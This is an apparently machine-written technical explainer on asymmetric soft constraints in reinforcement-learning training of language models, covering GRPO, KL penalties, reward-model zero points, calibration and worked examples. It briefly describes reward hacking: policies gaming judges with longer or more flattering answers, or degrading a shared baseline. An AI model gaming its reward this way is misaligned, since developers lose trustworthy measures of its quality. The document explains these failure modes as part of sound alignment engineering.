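# Asymmetric soft constraints in reinforcement learning from language-model scores

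## Training on scores and adding a soft constraint

Given the text so far, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program (often another language model) scores them, and the training process updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

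A single score rarely measures everything a developer cares about. Suppose one score measures the main goal and a second should stay at zero or above. To encourage this, an asymmetric soft constraint adds the second score to the reward and weights its negative values more heavily than its positive ones. The rule is simple, but its effect depends on the training procedure.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the model being trained, called the *policy*, samples several answers to a prompt x. A *scorer* gives each answer y a numerical reward R(y). The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and the next round uses the updated policy.

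Mathematically the policy is a probability distribution over answers, π(y | x), and the aim is to raise the average reward of the answers drawn from it. The obstacle is that usually nobody can differentiate the reward. The scorer may be a set of unit tests or a model behind a paid interface, and all that comes back is a number. The policy gradient gets round this, because it needs derivatives only of the policy's own probabilities:

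∇(average reward) = average over sampled answers of (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes answer y more probable. The factor in front of it sets the size of the update and whether the update raises or lowers the probability of y.

Subtracting the baseline b from each reward reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the average stays the same because probabilities always sum to one, so the same constant in front of every answer contributes nothing on average. If all rewards lie between 5 and 9 and b is zero, the update pushes up every answer it samples, including poor ones. If b is 6, the update pushes down an answer with a reward of 5. The difference between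 an answer's reward and the baseline is the answer's *advantage*.

The formula is limited because it directly pushes only on answers that the policy samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) showed this with a toy experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability it gave to a list of mostly swear words. Standard algorithms cut that probability quickly at first and then not much further, because the policy had nearly stopped producing the words and the updates could no longer push on them directly. The researchers write that heavier penalties on low-reward answers can speed the decline but usually reduce average performance.

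Where does the baseline come from? For some years the usual method trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the critic had to be about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which needs no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

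Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If eight answers have rewards 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2. The best answer therefore gets an advantage of (9 − 5)/2 = +2, the worst gets −1.5, and the two answers with reward 5 get 0. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability in one round. If all eight rewards are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so programmers either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. A penalty that gives one answer a very low reward affects the whole group, because it increases the standard deviation used to calculate every advantage.

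Most training set-ups add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and β sets the price. With β = 0.1, an answer that the policy has made ten times as probable as the reference model does costs 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. Zhao and colleagues give the usual reasons for the charge: without it, training on a reward model can end in degenerate text or in the same few answers over and over. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the standard implementation of GRPO puts the KL term in the loss and leaves the rewards alone, so the charge does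 not pass through the group standardisation. Some later variants drop it. Shen and colleagues cite DAPO, a modification of GRPO for long reasoning, whose designers expected the policy to travel far from its starting point and did not want an anchor.

### Where the scores come from

A *reward model* learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits scores whose difference predicts that choice. The probability that people prefer the first answer is usually modeled as σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two answers and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model's zero point is arbitrary.

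A *judge* is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion from a rubric, and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric has two merits, weighted 3 and 2, and a fault weighted −1, an answer with only the first merit and the fault scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

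A *classifier* sorts text into categories, and its raw output can serve as a reward. In the swear-word experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the raw "non-toxic" output of a toxicity classifier as the reward.

Scorers can also use a model's *log-probabilities*. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had the policy write out its reasoning, then used the log-probability it gave to a known reference answer as the reward. This method doesn't require sampling or grading an answer. It worked for both short mathematical answers and long free-form ones, whereas rewards based on the plain probability failed on the long ones because the chance of reproducing a long text word for word is practically zero.

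All four kinds only approximate what the developer wants, and training pushes the policy toward high scores even where the approximation is poor. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without improving what the developer meant to measure. For example, a policy trained against a judge may score higher by making its answers longer or more flattering but no better.

### Hard and soft constraints

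The constraint requires the second score, s, to be at least zero. A developer can make it hard, so that either the generator cannot produce violating answers or the program discards them before anyone uses them. The developer can instead make it soft, so that violating answers remain possible but earn less reward.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent across related questions, formulates both hard and soft constraints as optimisation problems. In the hard version, training considers only parameter settings that satisfy the consistency requirement exactly. The soft version adds the consistency score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary objective, and λ sets how much of that objective training may give up for a given gain in consistency. The paper's typical consistency score is 0 for a consistent pair of answers and −1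 for an inconsistent one. One weight is enough because this score is never positive. If a score can be positive or negative, the designer must also decide whether a point above zero should count as much as a point below.

Hard constraints are easy to enforce for some properties. For example, a generator that can emit only tokens allowed by a grammar will never write malformed code. But a filter needs a test that works when the model is used, and many interesting scores are available only during training, when the correct answer is on file. If the training program discards a violating answer from the batch, that answer has no advantage and contributes no gradient, so the policy doesn't learn directly to avoid it. A soft constraint instead keeps the answer in the batch and gives it a low reward.

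### A model that advises another model

One language model, the policy, writes advice on a question. A second model, whose parameters are frozen, reads the question and the advice and then answers. People build such pairs because companies serve the strongest models through interfaces that accept text but don't let customers change the weights. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained small advisors for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and gave the advisors the option of saying nothing.

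Let the task reward r be a judge's grade of the advice's quality, from 0 to 10. Let the constraint score s be how much the advice changes the frozen model's chance of answering correctly, in units of ten percentage points. If the frozen model gets a question right 50% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with the advice, s = +2. If the advice lowers that chance to 30%, s = −2. A score of zero means the advice made no difference, so zero has a clearer meaning here than it does for most scorers.

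In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured almost exactly this quantity. Their policy wrote reasoning for a frozen "executor" to follow. They ran the executor several times with the reasoning and several times without it, then took the difference between the success rates. Both sets of runs need a checkable answer, and they stopped measuring once training was over. A soft constraint is the natural choice here because the developer can measure harm during training but not afterwards, and so has to train the policy not to cause it.

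Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Advisor* that advice from an untrained advisor can make a model perform worse. On a benchmark of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone and 52.0% when an untrained advisor commented on its first attempt. After the advisor was trained with GRPO, the pair scored 76.8%. The test set had 25 cases, so the size of the drop is less certain than the fact that there was one. A second experiment is closer to the conflict between r and s, because the advisor was supposed to help a coding agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, finish in fewer steps. An untrained advisor cut the average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor on a reward that covered both correctness and efficiency brought the solved share back to 61.2% at 14.4 steps.

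So ordinary training can already repair a good deal of harm, at least on average. It seems harder for a model to learn not to interfere with questions that the frozen model would have got right anyway. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies a small model that writes hints for a larger model that answers questions about images. Imitating successful hints taught the small model how to correct mistakes but did little to teach it when to leave a correct answer alone, plausibly because the examples contained only hints that had turned out to be safe. A later stage of reinforcement learning supplied the contrast between safe and harmful hints, and most of the resulting gain came from questions that the larger model had already been answering correctly.

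### The asymmetric rule

The rule adds the constraint score to the task reward at one of two rates:

reward = r + a·s, if s is zero or more

reward = r + b·s, if s is negative

with b greater than a, and a at least zero. Set a = 1 and b = 5. Advice with s = +2 then gains 1 × 2 = +2, and advice with s = −2 gets 5 × (−2) = −10. If the judge gave both pieces of advice a 7 for quality, their total rewards are 9 and −3. The unit of s is a matter of convenience: measured in single percentage points, the same rule would have a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The ratio of b to a stays at 5 whatever the unit.

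With equal rates, the rewards for raising one question's score by twenty points and lowering another's by twenty add up to zero, but under the rule above they add up to −8. A developer who only wants the largest number of correct answers overall has no reason to prefer unequal rates, because breaking one answer cancels out fixing another. Unequal rates make sense when a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good, for instance when customers already rely on the frozen model and will notice if something that used to work no longer does.

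Han and colleagues kept the two sides equal. Half of their reward is the executor's success, and the other half is the quality score of the reasoning multiplied by the change in success rate, so at a given quality a loss of twenty points subtracts what a gain of twenty would add. Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, did not. They trained a small "guide" to write strategies for a frozen Claude model, and for a strategy in the required format the reward was

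R + constant + γJ − κ · max(0, −ΔR)

R is the frozen model's reward when it follows the strategy, and ΔR is R minus the reward it gets without any strategy. J is the score from a judge that grades the strategy and checks that it does not simply contain the answer. The last term is zero when the strategy raises the reward, and grows with the size of the drop when the strategy lowers it.

The bonus for helping is already inside R, so only the penalty appears as a separate term. If R₀ is the frozen model's reward without a strategy, then R = R₀ + ΔR, and R₀ is the same for every strategy on a given question. After substitution, a positive ΔR counts once and a negative ΔR counts 1 + κ times. This is the asymmetric rule with r = γJ, s = ΔR, a = 1 and b = 1 + κ. The remaining constants cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean, provided that every strategy in the group has the required format.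 Setting κ = 4 would reproduce the five-to-one ratio.

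## What makes a score positive

The effect of the asymmetric rule depends on where zero lies on the scorer's scale. If the two rates are equal, the position hardly matters, because adding 5 to every constraint score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If the rates differ, the same shift moves some answers from one rate to the other, so it no longer cancels. Because some scorers have no meaningful zero, a developer needs to check what a score of zero means before choosing a and b.

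### Scores learned from comparisons

Reward models are the worst case, because the usual formula for training them, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two scores. If annotators preferred answer 1 to answer 2, the training loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(R₁ − R₂)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer −1 and the other −3. The difference is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 4 and 2 but leaves the difference and the loss unchanged, so training on this loss doesn't favour either version. If positive scores are multiplied by a = 1 and negative scores by b = 5, however, the first version adds −5 and −15 to the two rewards, while the second adds +4 and +2. The shift changes both terms from negative to positive and shrinks the gap between the answers from 10 to 2.

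*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the arbitrary constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A score of zero might be close to the scores of the best answers to a medical question and the worst answers to a request for a poem. Collecting more comparisons doesn't determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

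Statisticians often set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores of all the items sum to zero. Zero is then the average score of the items in the set, so a developer who required s ≥ 0 would be requiring answers at least as good as that average, however good or bad it was.

The score's unit isn't fixed either, which matters because the rule adds b·s to a task reward with its own unit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues note in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* that the comparison loss keeps widening the gap between two scores without limit, so a reward model can give very different scores to answers that hardly differ. They added a ceiling on the gap, which is lower when the answers are more alike. This helps with the unit, but it doesn't determine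 where zero lies because the ceiling applies only to differences between scores.

### Subtracting a reference answer's score

A simple repair is to score a second, reference answer to the same prompt and subtract:

s = R(y) − R(y_ref)

Any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out. A score of zero now means the reward model predicts that half of people prefer the new answer and half prefer the reference. At s = +1 the predicted share for the new answer is 73%, and at s = −1 it is 27%.

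Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on rewards centred in this way and then passed through an S-shaped function. The centred versions beat the uncentred ones, and a single reference answer per prompt was enough. The researchers attribute the improvement to the policy starting as a copy of the model that wrote the references, so that centred rewards begin near zero, where the S-shaped curve is steepest. This is a reason to expect faster learning, but the experiment did not test a positivity requirement.

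The choice of reference also affects how strict the requirement is. One method that Fu and colleagues compared with their own subtracts the 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, about half its answers score below a randomly drawn reference answer, but about 85% score below that percentile. With b = 5, most answers would then receive the heavier penalty at the start of training. And if a reference answer itself contains dangerous instructions, an equally dangerous answer scores zero and passes.

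### Training on signed labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fixed zero by collecting a second kind of judgement. Crowdworkers ranked answers by harmlessness and also marked each one as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The team trained a cost model on both. Its output C is high for harmful answers, so the constraint score is s = −C. The loss keeps the comparison term and adds, for each answer,

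−log σ(label · C)

where the label is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A harmless answer with C = −2 adds about 0.13 to the loss. Raise all the costs by 5 and the same answer has C = 3 and adds about 3.05, so the shift that used to be free is now expensive. Dai and colleagues interpret the extra term as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

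The sign of the score matched the human label for 95.6% of answers in test data from the first of three training rounds. The figures fell to 84.5% and 85.9% in the second and third rounds, after the team had begun adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In those later rounds, the model gave about one answer in seven the wrong sign. With a = 1 and b = 5, an answer that should get s = +1 but gets −1 loses six points of reward.

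Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can give harmless answers positive costs. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the comparison term still raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Five answers make ten pairs but have only five labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels again for every pair. Suppose the worst of five harmless answers has a cost of 0 and the others have lower costs. Each of the worst answer's four comparisons pushes its cost up with a strength of less than 0.5, and each of its four label terms pushes the cost down with a strength of exactly 0.5, so the cost ends up below zero. If a programmer counted each label only once, the four upward pushes could outweigh the single downward push, so the objection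 is sound for that version of the loss.

Pandit and colleagues show two answers that the *Safe RLHF* cost model misjudged as harmful. In the first, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick. The model scored this 0.80, and scores above zero count as harmful. The second, a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70. The researchers attribute these errors to trigger words. Their own cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave the two answers 0.05 and 0.35, which both count as safe on its scale from 0 to 1. The researchers picked these two cases by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

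It is unclear whether labels alone are better. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, it reduced harm much less than the cost model trained on both rankings and labels. This is probably because a classifier only has to separate harmful answers from safe ones, whereas rankings also teach the model which of two harmful answers is worse. Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' system in about 60% of comparisons, but that system changed both the penalty and the cost model.

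Whichever loss a developer uses, which answers score above zero depends on the labelling instructions. Pandit and colleagues labelled any text with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, which puts more answers below zero than a narrower definition of harm would.

### Thresholds and calibration

A developer who already has a reward model can keep it and choose a threshold τ, so that s = R − τ. This takes a set of answers that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The developer fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities, the extra calibration step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for before anyone uses reward scores to gate unsafe output. Suppose the fitted curve is

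probability that the answer is acceptable = σ(1.2R − 3)

The probability reaches 50% at R = 2.5 and 90% at about R = 4.3, and the developer has to decide which of these values of R should count as zero. Because the constant differs between prompts, a single threshold can be right on average but too strict for one kind of prompt and too lenient for another.

A classifier's output p is meant to be the probability that an answer meets the requirement, so 0.5 seems the obvious threshold, which gives the score s = p − 0.5. This works if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 meet the requirement, and likewise for other values.

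In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for instructions that no simple rule can check, such as imitating a particular author's style. They automatically labeled answers as following the instruction if it was in the prompt when the answer was written, and as failing if it was not. They then compared several scorers with human rankings of 50 sets of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The classifier reached 61.2 and a Bradley–Terry model 48.8. A large model acting as a judge reached 73.2, but it took 35.7 seconds per set, compared with 0.3 for the classifier. These results don't test the 0.5 threshold, because a classifier could rank every set perfectly and still score all the answers above 0.5.

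A classifier's score depends on the mix of examples it was trained on, and Ren and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures. If 90% of a policy's answers follow the instruction, an answer that looks equally typical of both groups has a 90% chance of following it, but the classifier scores it 0.5. A cut at 0.5 would therefore penalise many answers that are probably fine. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by changing the share of failures, so a threshold that was correct at the start of training can be wrong by the end.

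Judges that give grades need the same check. If a judge gives almost every answer a 7 or an 8, then almost every answer meets the requirement when s = grade − 6, and hardly any does when s = grade − 9. Human labels for a sample of answers at each grade show where to set the cutoff.

Some developers read the judge's token probabilities instead of its written verdict. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues did this for mathematical solutions in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). After each step, they took the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. If the plus sign has a probability of 0.03 and the minus sign 0.01, the rescaled score is 0.75, even though the model would almost always have written something else. The researchers also had to correct a distortion that could arise when they scored several solutions in one prompt. The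 combined score became far too high when the proposed labels put the first error at the same position in every solution, regardless of where the errors were.

### Log-probabilities with and without reasoning

The log-probability of a correct answer can't be used as a constraint score on its own, because a probability is never above 1 and its logarithm is never above 0. Every answer would violate the requirement or, at best, just meet it. For a policy that writes out reasoning, a usable score compares two log-probabilities:

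s = log p(correct answer | question and reasoning) − log p(correct answer | question)

A score of zero now means the reasoning provided no information about the correct answer. *LegalΔ* (2025), which uses this quantity to train models on legal questions, identifies it as the pointwise mutual information between the reasoning and the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5, s = ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ +0.92 nats. If it instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, s = ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69 nats. With a = 1 and b = 5, these scores add +0.92 and −3.47 to the reward.

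This score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A fall from 90% to 45% gives a score of −0.69 nats, and so does a fall from 2% to 1%, although the first is 45 times larger in percentage points. For a single piece of reasoning, a score in nats and a score in percentage points always have the same sign, but their averages can have opposite signs. Suppose one piece of reasoning raises the probability from 50% to 90% and another lowers it from 50% to 20%. The average probability rises to 55%, but the average score is −0.16 nats. A requirement on the average can therefore be met on one scale and not on the other.

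*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) used a log-probability difference of this kind to train models on ordinary text. The model wrote a short thought before predicting the next token, and the reward was positive exactly when the thought made the real next token more probable than a baseline model did. The average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same tokens. This is evidence that the reward is a useful training signal, but not evidence about whether zero is a meaningful threshold. Every thought in a group shares the same baseline term, which cancels from the update when the training program subtracts the group's mean reward.

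The cancellation also applies to Kwiatkowski and colleagues' comparison of likelihood-based rewards. They rewarded only the first term, but subtracting the second would have made no difference with their method of computing advantages. On competition mathematics, a small Llama model trained this way solved 43.3% of problems when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 42.7% for one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. When the models sampled their tokens instead, they solved 34.7% and 41.4%, respectively. On long proofs, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and the trained model predicted the reference proofs no better than one trained to answer without reasoning.

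The researchers noticed a possible cause. Before training, the correct answer was more probable straight after the question than after the model's own reasoning. This means s typically started below zero, so an asymmetric rule would have applied its higher rate to most early attempts. To test the explanation, they first trained the model to give correct answers after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results were still no better than those of training without reasoning. At least some of the initial shortfall therefore came from an unfamiliar format, and penalising it would punish the policy for something other than poor reasoning.

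### Choosing the baseline

For the advisor, s measures a change from a baseline, so what the developer requires of the advisor depends on which baseline they choose. Suppose the frozen model succeeds 50% of the time alone, 60% of the time with a fixed instruction to check its work, and 57% of the time with the advisor's text. Measured against the model alone, as in the ExecTune penalty, s is +0.7 in units of ten percentage points. Measured against the fixed instruction, s is −0.3. A developer who uses the first baseline requires only that the advisor do no harm, while one who uses the second requires it to be at least as useful as an instruction that takes almost no effort to write.

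The developer also needs to measure the baseline accurately. Suppose a piece of advice has no effect on a question that the frozen model gets right half the time. If the developer estimates each success rate from eight runs, the measured s will be negative about 40% of the time, positive about 40% of the time and zero otherwise. When a and b are equal, these errors cancel on average, but with a = 1 and b = 5 they lower the advice's average reward by 3.9 points. More runs reduce this penalty, and reusing one carefully measured baseline for every piece of advice on a question avoids much of the extra computation.

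When the policy and the baseline come from the same model, the developer must also decide whether to update the baseline during training. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of predicting a token and improves to 50% without any written reasoning. A piece of reasoning that lowers the chance to 40% is now harmful, and it scores −0.22 nats against the current model, but it scores ln 2, or +0.69 nats, against the original. A frozen baseline therefore becomes easier to beat as the model improves. Hatamizadeh and colleagues warn that a baseline with no lag makes the score shrink towards zero and can lead to degenerate strategies, since a policy that shares its parameters with the baseline can gain by making the baseline worse. As a compromise, they used a slowly moving average that, at each step, gives the old baseline's parameters a weight of 99.9% and the current model's 0.1%.

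## Which answers the asymmetric rule favours

Once a developer has decided what a score of zero means, a and b determine how much task reward the policy should give up to meet the requirement. In simple cases, the developer can work out which answer earns the most reward with a few lines of arithmetic. This assumes that training finds the best policy for a given reward, which real training runs often fail to do.

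### A weighted score plus a penalty

The rule has two cases, but a single formula covers both:

constraint term = a·s − (b − a)·max(0, −s)

The term max(0, −s) is the size of the shortfall. When s is zero or more, the term is 0 and the formula reduces to a·s. When s is negative, the term equals −s, so the formula becomes a·s + (b − a)·s, which is b·s. A penalty that is zero when the requirement is met and otherwise proportional to the shortfall is called a *hinge penalty*.

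The asymmetric rule is therefore an ordinary weighted score plus an extra penalty on violations, weighted by b − a. With a = 1 and b = 5, advice with s = −2 loses 2 points through the weighted score and 8 through the extra penalty. If a = 0, only the hinge penalty remains, so a constraint score above zero adds nothing to the reward. If a = b, the extra penalty disappears. The ExecTune reward already had this form, with κ as b − a.

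A developer who only wants the advisor to do no harm has a reason to keep *a* small, because a large *a* gives the policy an incentive to sacrifice task reward for help that nobody required.

### Where the best answer lies

Suppose the advice that the judge grades most highly tends to mislead the frozen model. For each value of s, let r(s) be the highest task reward that any advice with that constraint score can get, measured relative to the best advice of all:

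r(s) = −½(s + 3)²

The advice with the highest grade has s = −3, so it lowers the frozen model's chance of success by 30 percentage points. Less harmful advice gets a lower grade, and each additional unit of s lowers the grade by more than the last. The slope of the curve at s = 0 is −3, so near that point raising s by one unit lowers the task reward by about 3 units.

Adding the constraint term gives these total rewards:

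| Rates | s = −3 | s = −2 | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = +1 | s = +2 | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | −6 | −4.5 | −4 | −4.5 | −7 | −10.5 | −1 |
| a = 1, b = 5 | −15 | −10.5 | −7 | −4.5 | −7 | −10.5 | 0 |
| a = 4, b = 5 | −15 | −10.5 | −7 | −4.5 | −4 | −4.5 | +1 |

In the first row, the penalty is too low. Moving from s = −1 to s = 0 loses 2.5 units of task reward and removes only 2 units of penalty, so the advice with the highest total reward still does some harm. In the second row, the penalty is high enough to raise s to zero, but the bonus of 1 is too small to raise it further. In the third row, the bonus is so large that the policy maximises its total reward by giving up task reward for surplus help.

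The same results follow from the slopes. Raising s lowers the objective by s + 3 per unit, so it is worthwhile as long as the rate is higher than that. Below zero the rate is b, so the policy should stop at s = b − 3 if that is negative. Above zero the rate is a, so it should stop at s = a − 3 if that is positive. If neither condition holds, the best value of s is zero, which happens whenever a is at most 3 and b is at least 3.

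Equal rates would give the same result only if the developer set both to exactly 3. With unequal rates, the developer needs to know only that the cost lies between a and b. This is because the constraint term has a corner at s = 0, where the value of one more unit drops from b to a. The exact-penalty theorem of constrained optimisation generalises the part of this result about b.

This is useful because questions vary in difficulty. The 3 in the formula for r(s) might be 0.5 for an easy question and 6 for a hard one. With a = 1 and b = 5, the best values of s on the easy, middle and hard questions are +0.5, 0 and −1. With both rates at 3, they are +2.5, 0 and −3. The equal rates produce a lot of surplus help on the easy question and a harmful answer, three units below zero, on the hard one, while the unequal rates keep all three answers close to the requirement.

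A policy trained this way will put many of its answers right at zero, with no safety margin, so a scorer that is slightly too generous will let slightly harmful answers through. A developer can add a margin by subtracting a constant, such as 0.5, from every constraint score. Knowing the slope at zero is enough to choose a penalty only if the curve bends steadily downwards, as this one does. If some answer with s = −1 earned 6 more units of task reward than the best answer at zero, a penalty of 5 would not rule it out, whatever the slope.

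### What the KL penalty leaves behind

So far the best policy has put all its probability on one answer. With a KL penalty it no longer does, because moving all the probability to one answer would take the policy too far from the reference model. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, put the formula back into the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the best policy.

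Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat this kind of training as one case of a more general problem, sampling from a base model's distribution after multiplying it by a function that scores whole answers. Nobody can compute the normalising constant Z for real text, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers.

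Let the reference model give a compliant answer 80% of the time and a violating one, with s = −1, 20% of the time. The violating answer earns 3 more units of task reward. Set β = 1 and a = 0. The violating answer's total reward is then higher by 3 − b, and under the best policy

odds of a violation = (0.2/0.8) · exp(3 − b)

Without a constraint (b = 0), 83% of the policy's answers violate the requirement. At b = 1, 65% still do. At b = 3, the penalty cancels the violating answers' advantage in task reward, and the violation rate returns to the reference model's 20%. At b = 5, the rate is 3.3%.

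The probability of a violation never reaches zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Each increase of about 2.3 in b (the natural logarithm of 10, times β) divides the odds of a violation by ten, so reducing violations to one in a thousand answers takes b ≈ 8.5. The violation rate at a given b also depends on how often the reference model gives the violating answer to that prompt. If the reference model gives it 90% of the time, the policy with b = 5 still gives it 55% of the time.

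A smaller β pushes the share of answers that are violations towards 0% or 100%, depending on b. At β = 0.1, fewer than one answer in a billion is a violation when b = 5, but nearly every answer is when b = 1. At b = 3, the share is 20% for any β.

A KL penalty also spreads out the best policy's probability in the earlier example with r(s). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the advice at s = −1, 0 and +1. With a = 1, b = 5 and β = 1, the best policy puts 86% of its probability on s = 0 and 7% on each of the other two.

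Raising b with everything else fixed can only reduce the share of violations under π*, because it multiplies the weight of every violating answer by a number below one and leaves the weights of compliant answers unchanged. If a developer raises b and sees more violations, either training has not reached π* or the score doesn't measure what the developer is counting.

Training can easily miss π*. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues describe standard algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy) as prone to dropping whole groups of answers that π* would keep. The divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is an average over answers sampled from π, so it penalises omissions only slightly. A policy also stops learning about bad answers once it rarely samples them, as the swear-word experiment showed. The 3.3% is the figure for π*, and a trained policy's figure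 could be higher or lower.

### When one rate would do

If the compliant answer in that example has s = +1, then with a = 0 and b = 5 the constraint terms are 0 for the compliant answer and −5 for the violating one. If both rates are 2.5 instead, the terms become +2.5 and −2.5, and the difference is still 5. The best policy violates the constraint 3.3% of the time in both cases, because adding 2.5 to every reward changes only Z. The two rules also produce identical updates under GRPO, since the added 2.5 cancels.

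When s can take only two values, as with any judge that returns only a pass or a fail, the asymmetry has no effect. Only the gap between the two terms matters, and a developer can produce any gap with a single weight. A developer who penalises failures five times as heavily as they reward passes has therefore effectively chosen one weight.

The two rules give different results once the degree of compliance varies. We can show this by adding a third answer with s = +3, which helps the frozen model more but earns 4 units less task reward than the answer with s = +1. In this example, the reference model gives the violating answer 20% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time.

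| Answer | Reference model | a = b = 2.5 | a = 0, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = −1, task reward +3 | 20% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| s = +1, task reward 0 | 40% | 26.4% | 92.1% |
| s = +3, task reward −4 | 40% | 71.8% | 1.7% |

With equal rates, the policy mostly gives the answer with the worst task reward, because two more units of s gain it 5 and lose it only 4 in task reward. The hinge penalty gives no credit for those extra units, so the policy settles on an answer that meets the requirement with less loss of task reward. But the policy commits more violations under the hinge penalty, 6.2% against 1.8%. The equal rates reduce violations partly by shifting probability towards answers with surplus help, and a developer who wants few violations, however much task reward is lost, might prefer them. The asymmetric rule encourages a policy to meet the requirement without rewarding any surplus, but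 it doesn't automatically make the policy safer.

Differences among violating answers also matter. The rule with b = 5 separates an answer with s = −1 from one with s = −3 by 10 points, while the rule with both rates at 2.5 separates them by only 5.

### Risk aversion and loss aversion

Economists call people *risk-averse* if they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. The asymmetric rule is risk-averse in this sense because a loss lowers the score more than an equal gain raises it. In the earlier example, a gain of twenty points on one question and an equal loss on another together scored −8, whereas advice that changed neither would have scored 0.

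The rule can also reverse a preference. Suppose one style of advice always gives s = +0.5, while a bolder style gives s = +4 on 60% of questions and s = −3 on the rest. The bold style averages +1.2, so it earns more when both rates are 1. With b = 5, its average constraint term is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6, well below the cautious style's +0.5.

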